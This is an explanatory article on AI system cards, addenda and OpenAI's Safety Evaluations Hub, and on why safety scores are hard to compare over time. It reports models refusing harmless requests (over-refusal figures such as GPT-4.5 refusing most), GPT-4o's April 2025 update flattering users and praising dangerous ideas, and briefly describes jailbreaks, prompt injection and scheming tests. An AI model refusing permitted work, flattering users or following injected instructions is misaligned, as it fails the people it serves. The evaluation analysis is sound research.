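# Living evaluation dashboards, system card addenda and renamed models: comparing AI model documentation over time

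## What system cards record and what comparing them requires

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model. It describes how the developer tested the model, what risks the tests revealed and what safeguards apply when the model is in use. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major language models, and much of what outsiders know about the safety of those models comes from them. Readers compare successive cards to find out whether a new model behaves better or worse than the one it replaces.

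Since 2025, OpenAI has published safety results not only in full cards but also on web pages that it updates, in short addenda for minor releases, and in cards for models whose names have changed. These newer formats can include more recent results, sometimes with older models re-tested on current tests. They can also leave a reader with two numbers from a year apart and no way to tell how they relate.

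### From the model card to the system card

System cards derive from the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a one- or two-page record of who built it, what it is for, which data the developers tested it on and how well it did. The group, most of whom worked at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, which is why later writers usually date the proposal to that year. Their main worry was that models work better for some groups of people than for others. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and the errors came to light only once the systems were in use, so they wanted developers to report results for each group. The paper also suggests a "model version" heading, where the developer explains how this version differs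 from earlier ones so that readers can match known bugs to the right version and compare models.

Nearly every widely used open model now has such a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. The cards' contents depended on each developer's habits, and the most popular models were no more fully documented than the rest. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) rates model cards as "limited" for comparing versions over time, though the rating appears in a table comparing them with the paper's own proposed replacement.

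A system card covers a whole AI system, such as a chatbot, which combines a model with hidden instructions, content filters, tools and monitoring. Any of these parts can let a harmful answer through or stop it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) credit Meta with formalizing the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system, not just the model. In *System Cards Go Hard*, a post on a software company's blog, Fakier tentatively traces the first system card to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and dates OpenAI's regular practice to GPT-4 in March 2023. Names for these documents vary between companies. Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models, and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose.

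The largest developers no longer publish one-page records. Willison reported in *System Card*, a weblog post of May 2025, that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For minor releases, developers often publish an addendum, a short document that updates an earlier card and refers back to it for the rest. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 is one example. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which described the company's safety measures as "largely the same" as those in two earlier cards. By late 2026, the list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included full cards, addenda and dated updates, among them an October 29 update to addendum-length material on GPT-6 Luna.

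The people who read these documents want different things from them. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list regulators, researchers and the companies that build on the models as readers; *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* adds journalists and the general public. A bank choosing a model may use the test results to decide where a human must check the output. A regulator may need to know whether a risk has grown since the last release, and both the European Union and California now require developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks. When Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, interviewed evaluators and policy staff, nearly all the evaluators asked whether they could re-run a test, while every policy participant asked who had reported the result. Both groups asked whether two scores can be compared.

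### What a published score depends on

Developers produce most safety scores in the same way. They send the model a fixed set of prompts, called test items, and collect the replies. A program called a grader, usually another language model following written instructions, then marks each reply as a pass or a fail. A metric combines these results into one number. OpenAI's content tests use a metric named not_unsafe, the share of replies that do not break the company's content policy, so a score of 0.95 means the grader marked five replies in a hundred as violations.

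A score therefore has at least four inputs:

S(model, test, grader, settings)

Here "test" covers both the items and the metric. Two published scores show a change in the model only if everything else stays the same.

A developer can serve several snapshots (exact, dated versions of a model) in turn under one product name. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" had ten documented releases in nineteen months under the same name. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can call a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall could not establish from the card which snapshot had produced the scores. Of the nine providers they examined, six published safety comparisons between versions, but only Anthropic named the snapshot it had tested. They gave Anthropic partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest results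 across several internal snapshots. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model on sale is the one described in the card.

Test names can be ambiguous too. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to MATH-500, one of a family of tests that share the name. A metric can also change while its name stays the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) offers a medical parallel. A new treatment is not shown to be better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. A larger sample does not help, since the two rates measure different things.

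Safety scores can depend heavily on the grader and its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' replies to 400 harmful requests and had a single language model grade them under twelve differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, equivalent to scores of 0.87 and 0.63 on a scale like not_unsafe, although the replies were identical. For GPT-4.1 the range was only 2.1 points. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks throughout, while those in the middle changed places. Zhang had no human verdicts for comparison, so the results cannot establish which wording is right. Replacing the grading model has effects of a similar size. *MUSE* (2026) reports a trial on 190 replies in which GPT-4o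 judged that the tested model had complied with a harmful request in 12.1% of cases, while GPT-5.2, given identical instructions, put the figure at 4.7%.

Evaluation settings include how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, whether it has tools, whether the developer has switched its safeguards on or off, and the form of the question. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items as multiple-choice and open questions and found that measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of that difference came from the grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. Readers comparing two system cards have the same trouble separating the effects of settings from those of grading, usually with less information.

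Published results seldom state all this. Reuel and colleagues checked about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to re-run the test. Developers' own reports had such gaps more often than those of outside testers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

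### Splitting the difference between two cards

Suppose a developer reports 0.95 for model A in one card and 0.88 for its successor B in the next, under the same test name. (The figures are invented.) In between, the developer replaced the easier prompts with harder ones, so the old test T1 became T2. Grader and settings stayed as they were and can drop out of the notation. The reader sees a fall of 0.07, and that fall is the sum of two parts:

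S(B, T2) − S(A, T1) = [S(B, T2) − S(A, T2)] + [S(A, T2) − S(A, T1)]

The left-hand bracket is the change in the model, with both models on the new test. The right-hand bracket is the change in the measurement, with the old model on both tests. Separating the two requires S(A, T2), the old model's score on the new test. If A scores 0.80 there, the model improved by 0.08 and the harder test lowered the score by 0.15. If A scores 0.92, the model got worse by 0.04 and the test lowered the score by the other 0.03. The two published scores are consistent with both cases. The reader would know which is true if the developer had re-tested A and printed the result in the new card. The same holds if the grader and the settings change along with the test, provided that A runs under all the new conditions.

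The size of an improvement still depends on the test, so neither the old items nor the harder test gives the true figure. B might score 0.97 on the old items, a gain of 0.02 where the harder test showed 0.08, because a model that starts at 0.95 has little room to rise.

Sometimes the new card leaves A out but includes a third model, C, that also appears in the old card. The change in the score of this common model shows roughly how far the measurement has moved. If C fell from 0.90 to 0.78, the new test seems to lower scores by about 0.12, which would put A near 0.83 and make B the better model. This estimate can be badly wrong, because a change in conditions may affect models differently. Gringras tested models on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, first directly and then inside software that splits a task among several calls to the model. Claude Opus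 4.6 lost 16.8 points under that change while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items, so using either model to correct the other's score would have moved it in the wrong direction.

### Why developers have to replace tests

A developer may have a good reason to make a test harder, because a test can reach saturation, where models score so high that it no longer separates them. For example, one model might score 0.985 on 400 prompts and its successor 0.990, a difference of six failures versus four. The usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). By this formula, chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.015 between two such models, three times the gap observed.

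In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure benchmark saturation. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores converge. They rated 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The exact count depends on their choice to use the square root of the number of test items in the formula, instead of the number itself, to keep very large tests from dominating. With the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the five saturation bands, though the order from most to least saturated hardly changes. All 60 are public-facing text benchmarks of the kind used in leaderboards, and many test knowledge, reasoning and coding, so the result is at most suggestive for developers' in-house safety tests.

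They advise enlarging tests, refreshing the items and deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. Keeping the items secret did not seem to help, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. They also point out that saturation can be good news, especially for a safety test, because if the test was sound, models scoring near the ceiling may simply have mastered the task.

So a missing or altered test is weak evidence of concealment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, however, that a saturated test may still work as a coarse filter. That is useful for safety, because a model that dropped from 0.99 to 0.90 on an old, easy test would deserve attention. This is a reason to run old and new tests side by side for at least one release, which would also supply the missing S(A, T2).

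### Three ways to lose a comparison

A reader trying to compare a new model with an old one can fail for three reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

A score needed for a comparison may never have been published. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or on MATH-500, and took saturation to be a common reason for such gaps. It adds that a developer may leave out a result because of cost or because it does not suit the company's positioning, and an outsider often cannot tell which. Filling the gap would require someone with access to the model to run the test, and Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it.

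A published score may also be impossible to compare with others. *EvalCards* (2025) tried to document Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and found results scattered across developer documentation and a blog post, but could not establish which metric Google had used or how it had prompted the model. The developer can fix this by stating the test conditions or re-testing the older model. Outsiders can make a rough comparison if both sets of results include the same model.

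The last possibility is that the developer published the number under clear conditions, but it has since disappeared. The owner of a web page can replace its contents, so that a citation leads to different figures from the ones the writer saw, whereas a saved copy of a dated PDF stays the same. When providers' documentation had changed, Abraham and Bucknall reconstructed the earlier versions from copies in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, taken twelve, six, three and one months before their scoring date. This method works only if the archive saved the right page at the right time, with its tables intact.

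## OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public web page showing how its models scored on a shared set of safety tests. Until then, such scores had appeared mainly in system cards, one release at a time. OpenAI promised to keep updating the hub, which made it a living page, one whose owner replaces or extends its contents after publication.

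### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's safety reporting had drawn criticism that spring. In *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*, published by TechCrunch on the day of the launch, Wiggers (2025) described complaints that the company had reportedly rushed safety tests of some flagship models and released no technical report for others. Wiggers also mentioned an older accusation that chief executive Sam Altman had misled OpenAI executives about safety reviews before his brief removal in November 2023.

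The most recent problem involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and applauded bad or even dangerous ideas. Altman acknowledged the problem on 28 April, and OpenAI withdrew the update and published an account of what had gone wrong on 2 May. 이 (2025) summarizes that account in *Safety evaluations hub*, a set of seminar slides from Seoul National University. OpenAI had given user ratings so much weight in training that they weakened the main reward signal, and it had no assessment for flattery.

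Citing a Korean business newspaper, 이 writes in the slides that the hub's stated purpose was transparency but its real purpose was to answer the controversy over GPT-4o's April update. The timing is consistent with that, but OpenAI described the hub as part of a wider effort to communicate more proactively about safety. The hub also had no test for flattery, so readers could not use it to check whether the problem with the update had been fixed.

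### Four groups of tests

An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), marked "Last updated: May 14, 2025", preserves much of the original wording. It is a good guide to the content, because press reports from the week of the launch quote several of its sentences word for word and 이's slides list the same tests and metrics. The copy has the explanations but no scores. The fullest account of the scores from the time is eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025), published on 19 May, which gives their range across models.

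| Test | Metric | Range across models, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | not_unsafe | about 0.99 for most models |
| Disallowed content, harmless requests | not_overrefuse | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | goodness@0.1 | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | safety score | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| SimpleQA | accuracy | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.41 to 0.86 |
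| PersonQA | accuracy | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| PersonQA | hallucination rate (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Instruction hierarchy, system against user | pass rate | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Instruction hierarchy, developer against user | pass rate | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| Instruction hierarchy, system against developer | pass rate | 0.55 to 0.93 |

The disallowed-content tests checked whether a model complied with requests that break OpenAI's policies, such as requests for hateful material or illicit advice. OpenAI used a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set, and published neither. An automatic grader marked the replies. Besides not_unsafe, OpenAI reported not_overrefuse, the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The second metric is needed because a model that refused everything would score a perfect 1.00 on not_unsafe. In May 2025 most models scored close to 1.00 on not_unsafe,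 but even the best of them on not_overrefuse, o3-mini, refused a fifth of the harmless requests.

Jailbreaks are prompts written to trick a model out of its safety training. StrongReject, an academic benchmark, tests models against common jailbreak techniques from the research literature. OpenAI scores it with goodness@0.1, which measures how safe the model's replies are under the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt. If the benchmark had thirty techniques, only the three that worked best against a given prompt would count. OpenAI also used jailbreaks that people had written during red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. Models did far better on these, and eWEEK concluded that they resist manual attacks but remain vulnerable to automated ones. That conclusion may be too strong, because OpenAI did not say it scored the human-written prompts only on the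 most effective tenth, so some of the gap could come from the metric.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI measured hallucinations with SimpleQA, a public set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA, an unpublished set of questions about people. The models could not browse the web, and OpenAI expected browsing to improve at least some of the results. The scores therefore describe the model without browsing more than the product most people use.

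The instruction-hierarchy tests checked whether a model given conflicting instructions obeyed the one with the highest priority. OpenAI trains its models to put system messages first, then messages from developers (the companies and programmers who build on the model), then messages from users. The page describes two further tasks of this kind. In one, the model plays a mathematics tutor who must not give away the answer, and in the other it has to keep a phrase or password secret. The lowest score in the group, 0.15, came from conflicts between developers and users, so at least one model usually let the user override the developer.

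Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists the hub's models as "GPT-4.1 through 4.5". eWEEK also mentions o3-mini, GPT-4 Turbo and dated snapshots of GPT-4o, such as GPT-4o-2024-05-13. With these dated snapshots, the hub identified model versions more precisely than the GPT-5 system card did three months later.

OpenAI acknowledged that the hub held a "subset" of its safety tests, covered only text and was "only intended to provide a snapshot". It referred readers who wanted a fuller picture to its system cards, research releases and assessments under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating models' dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards that each rating requires. For example, the GPT-4.5 system card includes a refusal test that combined text with images, which put it outside the hub's text-only scope. GPT-4.5 scored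 0.31 on the test's not_overrefuse metric, against 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for o1, meaning that it refused more than two thirds of the harmless requests.

Engadget objected that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses what to share, so nobody can be sure that it shares every problem. The same is true of system cards, but on a living page the company also chooses what to keep.

### The case for continuous publication

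A system card describes a model at launch, but developers keep changing models after that, often without changing the name. GPT-4o's launch documents, for example, could not have warned readers about the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers a month before the hub opened, states that a system's behavior can change through further training, so risk scores "may need ongoing validation". It also says that OpenAI keeps evaluating models after release and revises its tests as new kinds of misuse appear. If OpenAI has the newer results anyway, there is a good argument for publishing them, because a business choosing between models today has little use for year-old scores from a version that OpenAI may no longer serve.

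In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI noted that the comparison scores for live models such as o3 came from the latest versions of those models and could differ slightly from the scores at launch. A reader who has only the o3 card cannot tell how large any differences are.

A single page can also report every model's score on the same test, whereas ten system cards may use up to ten sets of prompts, graders and settings. In an August update to its GPT-5.6 documentation, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier cards should generally not be compared directly with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets had changed. A hub can keep scores comparable if the company retests older models each time it changes a test. In the example of models A and B, retesting would supply the missing S(A, T2), the old model's score on the new test. In the May 2025 text, OpenAI did not state when it had tested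 each model or whether it had used the same version of the grader for all of them, so readers had to assume that scores in the same table were comparable.

OpenAI also gave saturation as a reason for regularly updating its methods. Most models scored about 0.99 on the standard not_unsafe metric, so it could hardly show whether the next model was any safer, while StrongReject scores still ranged from 0.23 to 0.85. On a living page, the company can replace a saturated test and run the new one on older models that are still in use. It can also test those models against attacks devised after their release.

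The hub may also have filled a gap by documenting models that had no system card. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' policy pages, captured the list of system cards on OpenAI's main safety page in June 2026. The list runs from GPT-5.3-Codex back to GPT-4o's image generation and has no entry for GPT-4.1.

All of this is a case for publishing new results. None of it requires the company to take down the old ones.

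### How the tests had changed by early 2026

*OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an undated tutorial that was online by February 2026, describes a later version of the page. The four groups of tests are the same as in May 2025, as are StrongReject, the human-sourced jailbreaks and PersonQA, but three details differ.

The clearest change is in disallowed content. The tutorial lists the standard refusal test, now described as "largely saturated"; the challenging refusal test; and Production Benchmarks, a newer and harder set made up largely of multi-turn conversations. OpenAI had introduced Production Benchmarks in the GPT-5 card of August 2025, where it also described the standard set as relatively saturated, so the hub probably followed the card. The hub showed the old and new tests together for a time, but the tutorial reproduces no scores and does not show whether OpenAI had run both on any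 model.

not_overrefuse is missing from the tutorial altogether. That is weak evidence that OpenAI had dropped it, because the tutorial is a summary that sets out to give the key metric, and its writer may have left the other one out. If OpenAI did drop it, readers lost the figure on which the models of May 2025 had differed most within that group, and with it the check on models that earn a high safety score by refusing too much.

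The third difference is in the hallucination tests, where the tutorial specifies a variant of SimpleQA named "simpleqa-verified", which suggests that someone checked or corrected the questions. The tutorial lists 4,000 questions, the same number as in the original, but this may be left over from the older description. Because the tests have different names, a SimpleQA score from May 2025 shouldn't be compared directly with a simpleqa-verified score from 2026 unless a model has taken both.

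The dates of these changes remain unknown, and OpenAI never committed to a timetable for updates. It said on X that it would update the hub "periodically", Wiggers quotes a plan to update it with "major model updates", and The Asia Business Daily's *Irrelevant Answers... OpenAI to Continuously Disclose AI Model Safety Assessments* reports a promise to update it whenever there were significant developments. A reader who finds an old date on the page therefore cannot tell whether an update is overdue.

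The surviving copy is dated 14 May, but even that date is doubtful. *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), an Investing.com report from the day of the launch, calls the first group of tests "harmful content", as do 이's slides of 20 May. The copy calls this group "disallowed content" and lacks the phrase about major model updates. Perhaps OpenAI reworded the page without changing the date, or perhaps the page and the announcement were worded differently at launch and the copy preserves only one version. The change of name did not affect any score, but if OpenAI could reword a heading without updating the date, readers can't be sure it would mark a changed score.

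The copy has no change log (a dated list of the owner's edits after publication) and no links to earlier versions. The tutorial does not mention either feature. It also does not name any models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had removed GPT-4 Turbo, the older GPT-4o snapshots or any other model in the first version from the page by then.

### Whether OpenAI still maintains the hub

In October 2025, OpenAI still linked to the hub in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a short public overview of its safety work that lists the hub under "Transparency", next to system cards and threat reports.

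On the versions of its main safety page that ConductAtlas captured in June and August 2026, OpenAI invites readers to explore the "deployment safety hub", a separate, newer site where it publishes its system cards and addenda. Neither version mentions the Safety Evaluations Hub, and neither does the November text of the same page, OpenAI's *Safety at every step*. The newer site's front page doesn't mention it either, although OpenAI lists "how deployed models perform in evaluations" among the site's purposes, and that was much of what the old hub reported.

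However, as of 23 November 2026, OpenAI still stated in its instructions for developers on safety checks that it "publishes results in the model evaluations hub", presumably meaning the Safety Evaluations Hub. OpenAI had edited the instructions not long before, since their sample code uses the recent model GPT-6.1 Terra. But they open with checks introduced with GPT-5, so the sentence about the hub may be left over from an earlier version.

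None of these documents contains an announcement that the hub has closed or evidence of an update after early 2026. It is unclear whether the hub ever included results for the GPT-6 generation. OpenAI most likely shifted its attention to the newer site without formally closing the hub, but this is an inference from where the company places its links.

### Citing a hallucination score a year later

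Suppose a writer reported in May 2025 that one of OpenAI's models had a hallucination rate of 0.41 on SimpleQA, and cited the hub's URL. A year later, a reader wants to check the figure.

The link leads to the current version of the page, where OpenAI had replaced plain SimpleQA with simpleqa-verified by early 2026. A reader might find a rate of 0.36 there for the same model, instead of the rate the writer cited. The writer may have copied the number wrongly, OpenAI may have re-tested a newer version of the model, or the corrected questions may be easier. The page as the tutorial describes it doesn't show which explanation is right. If the model is no longer in the table, the reader has no current rate to compare with the cited one.

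The lowest SimpleQA hallucination rate in the range eWEEK reported was 0.41, so some model had that score in the week of the launch, and a citation of 0.30 from the same week would have to be wrong. eWEEK did not report which model scored 0.41.

The reader could turn to the model's system card, since OpenAI wrote that the hub's tests also appear in the cards. The GPT-4.5 card, for example, is a fixed PDF that lists scores on the challenging refusal test of 0.85 for GPT-4.5, 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for o1. But a card gives the score at launch, whereas OpenAI set up the hub so that it could publish later ones. If a card and a citation of the hub disagree, both may be correct. GPT-4.1 may not have a card.

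An archived copy from the right week would settle the matter if it includes the scores. It may not, because visitors to the page selected the tests and models they wanted to compare. The unofficial copy preserves the definitions of both hallucination metrics but no results.

The reader could also rerun SimpleQA, which is public, as long as OpenAI still serves the same model snapshot and the reader can match the grader and settings. OpenAI has not published the PersonQA questions, so the reader cannot rerun that test.

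Even a reader who recovers the number has to work out what it measured. In the May 2025 text OpenAI defined the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated, and described both tests as measuring accuracy on "attempted answers", which seems to exclude questions that the model declined. eWEEK's figures do not fit that description. If both metrics covered attempted answers only, and every wrong answer counted as a hallucination, then each model's two scores would add up to 1:

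accuracy + hallucination rate = 1

The model with the lowest SimpleQA accuracy, 0.09, would then have had a hallucination rate of 0.91, but the highest rate eWEEK reports is 0.86. At least one of the metrics must therefore have been calculated differently, most likely by counting declined questions in the total. This affects what someone citing the rate can claim, because under that rule a model's rate can fall when it declines more questions, even if it answers no more of them correctly.

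A careful writer in May 2025 could have avoided most of these problems by saving an image of the table and recording the exact snapshot, the test name, the metric, the date of the visit and the fact that the model was tested without browsing. ConductAtlas keeps a similar record of OpenAI's main safety page. It gives each version a time, an identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does), and shows the old and new wording side by side. OpenAI could have provided a similar record for the hub by attaching a dated file of scores to each update, while still showing the latest results on the page.

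## The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 addenda

Addenda avoid the hub's main weakness because each is a dated PDF, so a reader who follows a citation a year later should find the same scores. But a short document may contain few scores to cite. OpenAI updated its GPT-5 documentation this way three times in late 2025, with an addendum on sensitive conversations on 27 October, another for GPT-5.1 on 12 November and a longer update for GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

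All three build on OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August. The card covers two main models, gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, and the faster gpt-5-main. OpenAI compared both with their predecessors on many safety tests and measured dangerous capabilities. It also described its safeguards against biological misuse and reported on more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers. On OpenAI's website, the card is about 125,000 characters long, compared with about 8,500 for the GPT-5.1 addendum and 48,000 for the GPT-5.2 update. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 include a section that OpenAI added in April 2026. The GPT-5.1 PDF has four pages and the GPT-5.2 PDF has 26.

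| Test | GPT-5 card (August) | GPT-5.1 addendum (November) | GPT-5.2 update (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, standard set | scores | dropped as saturated | dropped as saturated |
| Disallowed content, Production Benchmarks | scores | scores | scores |
| Mental health and emotional reliance | planned | scores | scores |
| Jailbreaks | scores | scores | scores |
| Harmful requests with images | scores | scores | scores |
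| Sycophancy | scores | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Instruction hierarchy | scores | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Prompt injection | scores | not mentioned | scores, different tests |
| Hallucination | scores | not mentioned | scores, fewer tests |
| Deception | scores | not mentioned | scores |
| Health advice | scores | not mentioned | scores |
| Languages other than English | scores | not mentioned | scores |
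| Bias | scores | not mentioned | scores, different test |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | no separate test | not mentioned | scores |
| Attacks by outside testers | results | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Biological capability | scores | by reference | scores |
| Biological safeguards | scores | by reference | by reference |
| Cyberattack capability | scores | conclusion only | scores |
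| AI self-improvement | scores | conclusion only | scores |
| Scheming, tested by Apollo Research | scores | not mentioned | summary without scores |

"By reference" means OpenAI points to an earlier card instead of giving new results. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read.

### Four pages on GPT-5.1

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports numbers for content, jailbreak and image tests. Within those limits it is a good comparison, because it lists each new model next to its predecessor on the same test. For GPT-5.1 Instant it lists two predecessors, the versions of 15 August and 3 October. In the notation used earlier, the addendum reports S(A, T2).

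OpenAI also acknowledges "light regressions" in GPT-5.1 Thinking, whose not_unsafe score fell from 0.815 to 0.747 for harassment, from 0.883 to 0.839 for hateful language, and from 0.906 to 0.895 for disallowed sexual content. The table shows a wider decline, with GPT-5.1 Thinking scoring lower than gpt-5-thinking in ten of thirteen categories, though often only slightly. The score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.953 to 0.901, a bigger drop than the one for hateful language.

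Some of these score changes are probably noise. In December, OpenAI again published GPT-5.1 Thinking's scores on the same benchmarks, and the score for sexual content involving minors was back up to 0.935, while the personal data score had dropped from a perfect 1.000 to 0.931. OpenAI explained only that it had used the latest versions of older models and that results vary. The harassment and hate scores stayed low, at 0.749 and 0.824, so those two regressions look real.

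The largest regression on images, from 0.976 to 0.936 for self-harm, is doubtful for another reason. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.941 on that test, and OpenAI staff who read the failures found that the grader had wrongly marked some replies as unsafe. The same fault may have lowered GPT-5.1's score.

The addendum includes early measurements of how often the new models misbehaved with real users in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The August card had live measurements only for flattery and deception. The live results sometimes differ from those in prepared conversations. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the prepared conversations (0.785 against 0.812) but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. OpenAI explains that the prepared conversations are close to a worst case,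 very long and seeded with bad replies from older models. That's a reasonable explanation, but OpenAI gives the live results only in words, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

In a weblog post with the same title as the addendum, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison called the addendum "somewhat frustrating". OpenAI had given little beyond category names to show what its Production Benchmarks test. Willison had to look up the meaning of the two newest categories in the October addendum, which he had missed when it came out.

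### No "plausible chance"

The GPT-5.1 addendum covers dangerous capabilities in one paragraph. OpenAI continues to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk in biology and chemistry, as it did GPT-5. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, OpenAI writes that evaluations of near-final versions show no "plausible chance of reaching a High threshold". The addendum does not name the evaluations or give any scores.

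The phrase comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a report on its safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In self-improvement, it reaches High if it is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

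Whether the missing scores are consistent with OpenAI's policy depends on what kind of release GPT-5.1 was. The framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release externally, but it covers incremental updates only where capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly. OpenAI promises to publish capability results for "major deployments" but does not define the term. It seems to have regarded GPT-5.1 as an update, in which case the missing scores are consistent with its policy. Still, the finding that the model had no plausible chance of reaching High must rest on some results, and outsiders can't check it without them.

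OpenAI did have some of these results. Six days later it published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), for a coding model, with tests in all three areas of dangerous capability. The card includes GPT-5.1 for comparison. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.1 scored highest on TroubleshootingBench, where models look for errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, if refusals count as failures. Its score was three percentage points above that of an earlier coding model. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a review of the coding model, mentions the card's 27 pages and suggests that the model could be called the "real" GPT-5.1. Readers who wanted GPT-5.1's biology results in November had to look in this card, which was for a different product.

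### Following the references

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as "largely the same" as before and refers readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 documents. The GPT-5.1 addendum uses the same words and refers readers to the GPT-5 card. The GPT-5 card refers them to the card for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, for a full account of the biological threats OpenAI has in mind and how it responds to newly found weaknesses. Someone who wants to know what protects GPT-5.2 therefore needs three GPT-5 documents, plus a fourth for the reasoning behind the safeguards. They also have to guess what "largely" leaves out, and assume that anything the later documents don't mention is unchanged.

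That assumption is sometimes hard to apply. In August, OpenAI said that two automatic monitors covered all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and its smaller "mini" version. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether a reply is safe to show. OpenAI did not include gpt-5-main. GPT-5.1 Instant, the next version of the faster model, can decide to reason before answering, which makes it harder to match to either earlier model. In November, OpenAI wrote that it would treat "GPT-5.1" as High risk and keep the corresponding safeguards, without naming a variant. In December, it wrote that it had done so for gpt-5.1-thinking. A reader can't tell from these statements whether the monitors also check GPT-5.1 Instant.

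Coverage by reference is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. The monitors are separate models that OpenAI can use unchanged with a new release, so earlier measurements of them should roughly carry over. In the GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI reprinted the results from ChatGPT agent, where the reasoning monitor had caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

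Refusals depend on how OpenAI trained the particular model, so results can vary a good deal between models. In August, gpt-5-thinking gave an acceptable reply to 92.1% of the difficult prompts that specialists with relevant doctorates had written to extract dangerous biological information, compared with 82.9% for o3. OpenAI published no such figure for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2.

### The October addendum on sensitive conversations

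A short addendum can also be more informative than the card it amends. OpenAI's three-page *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 3 October without a new version number, after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

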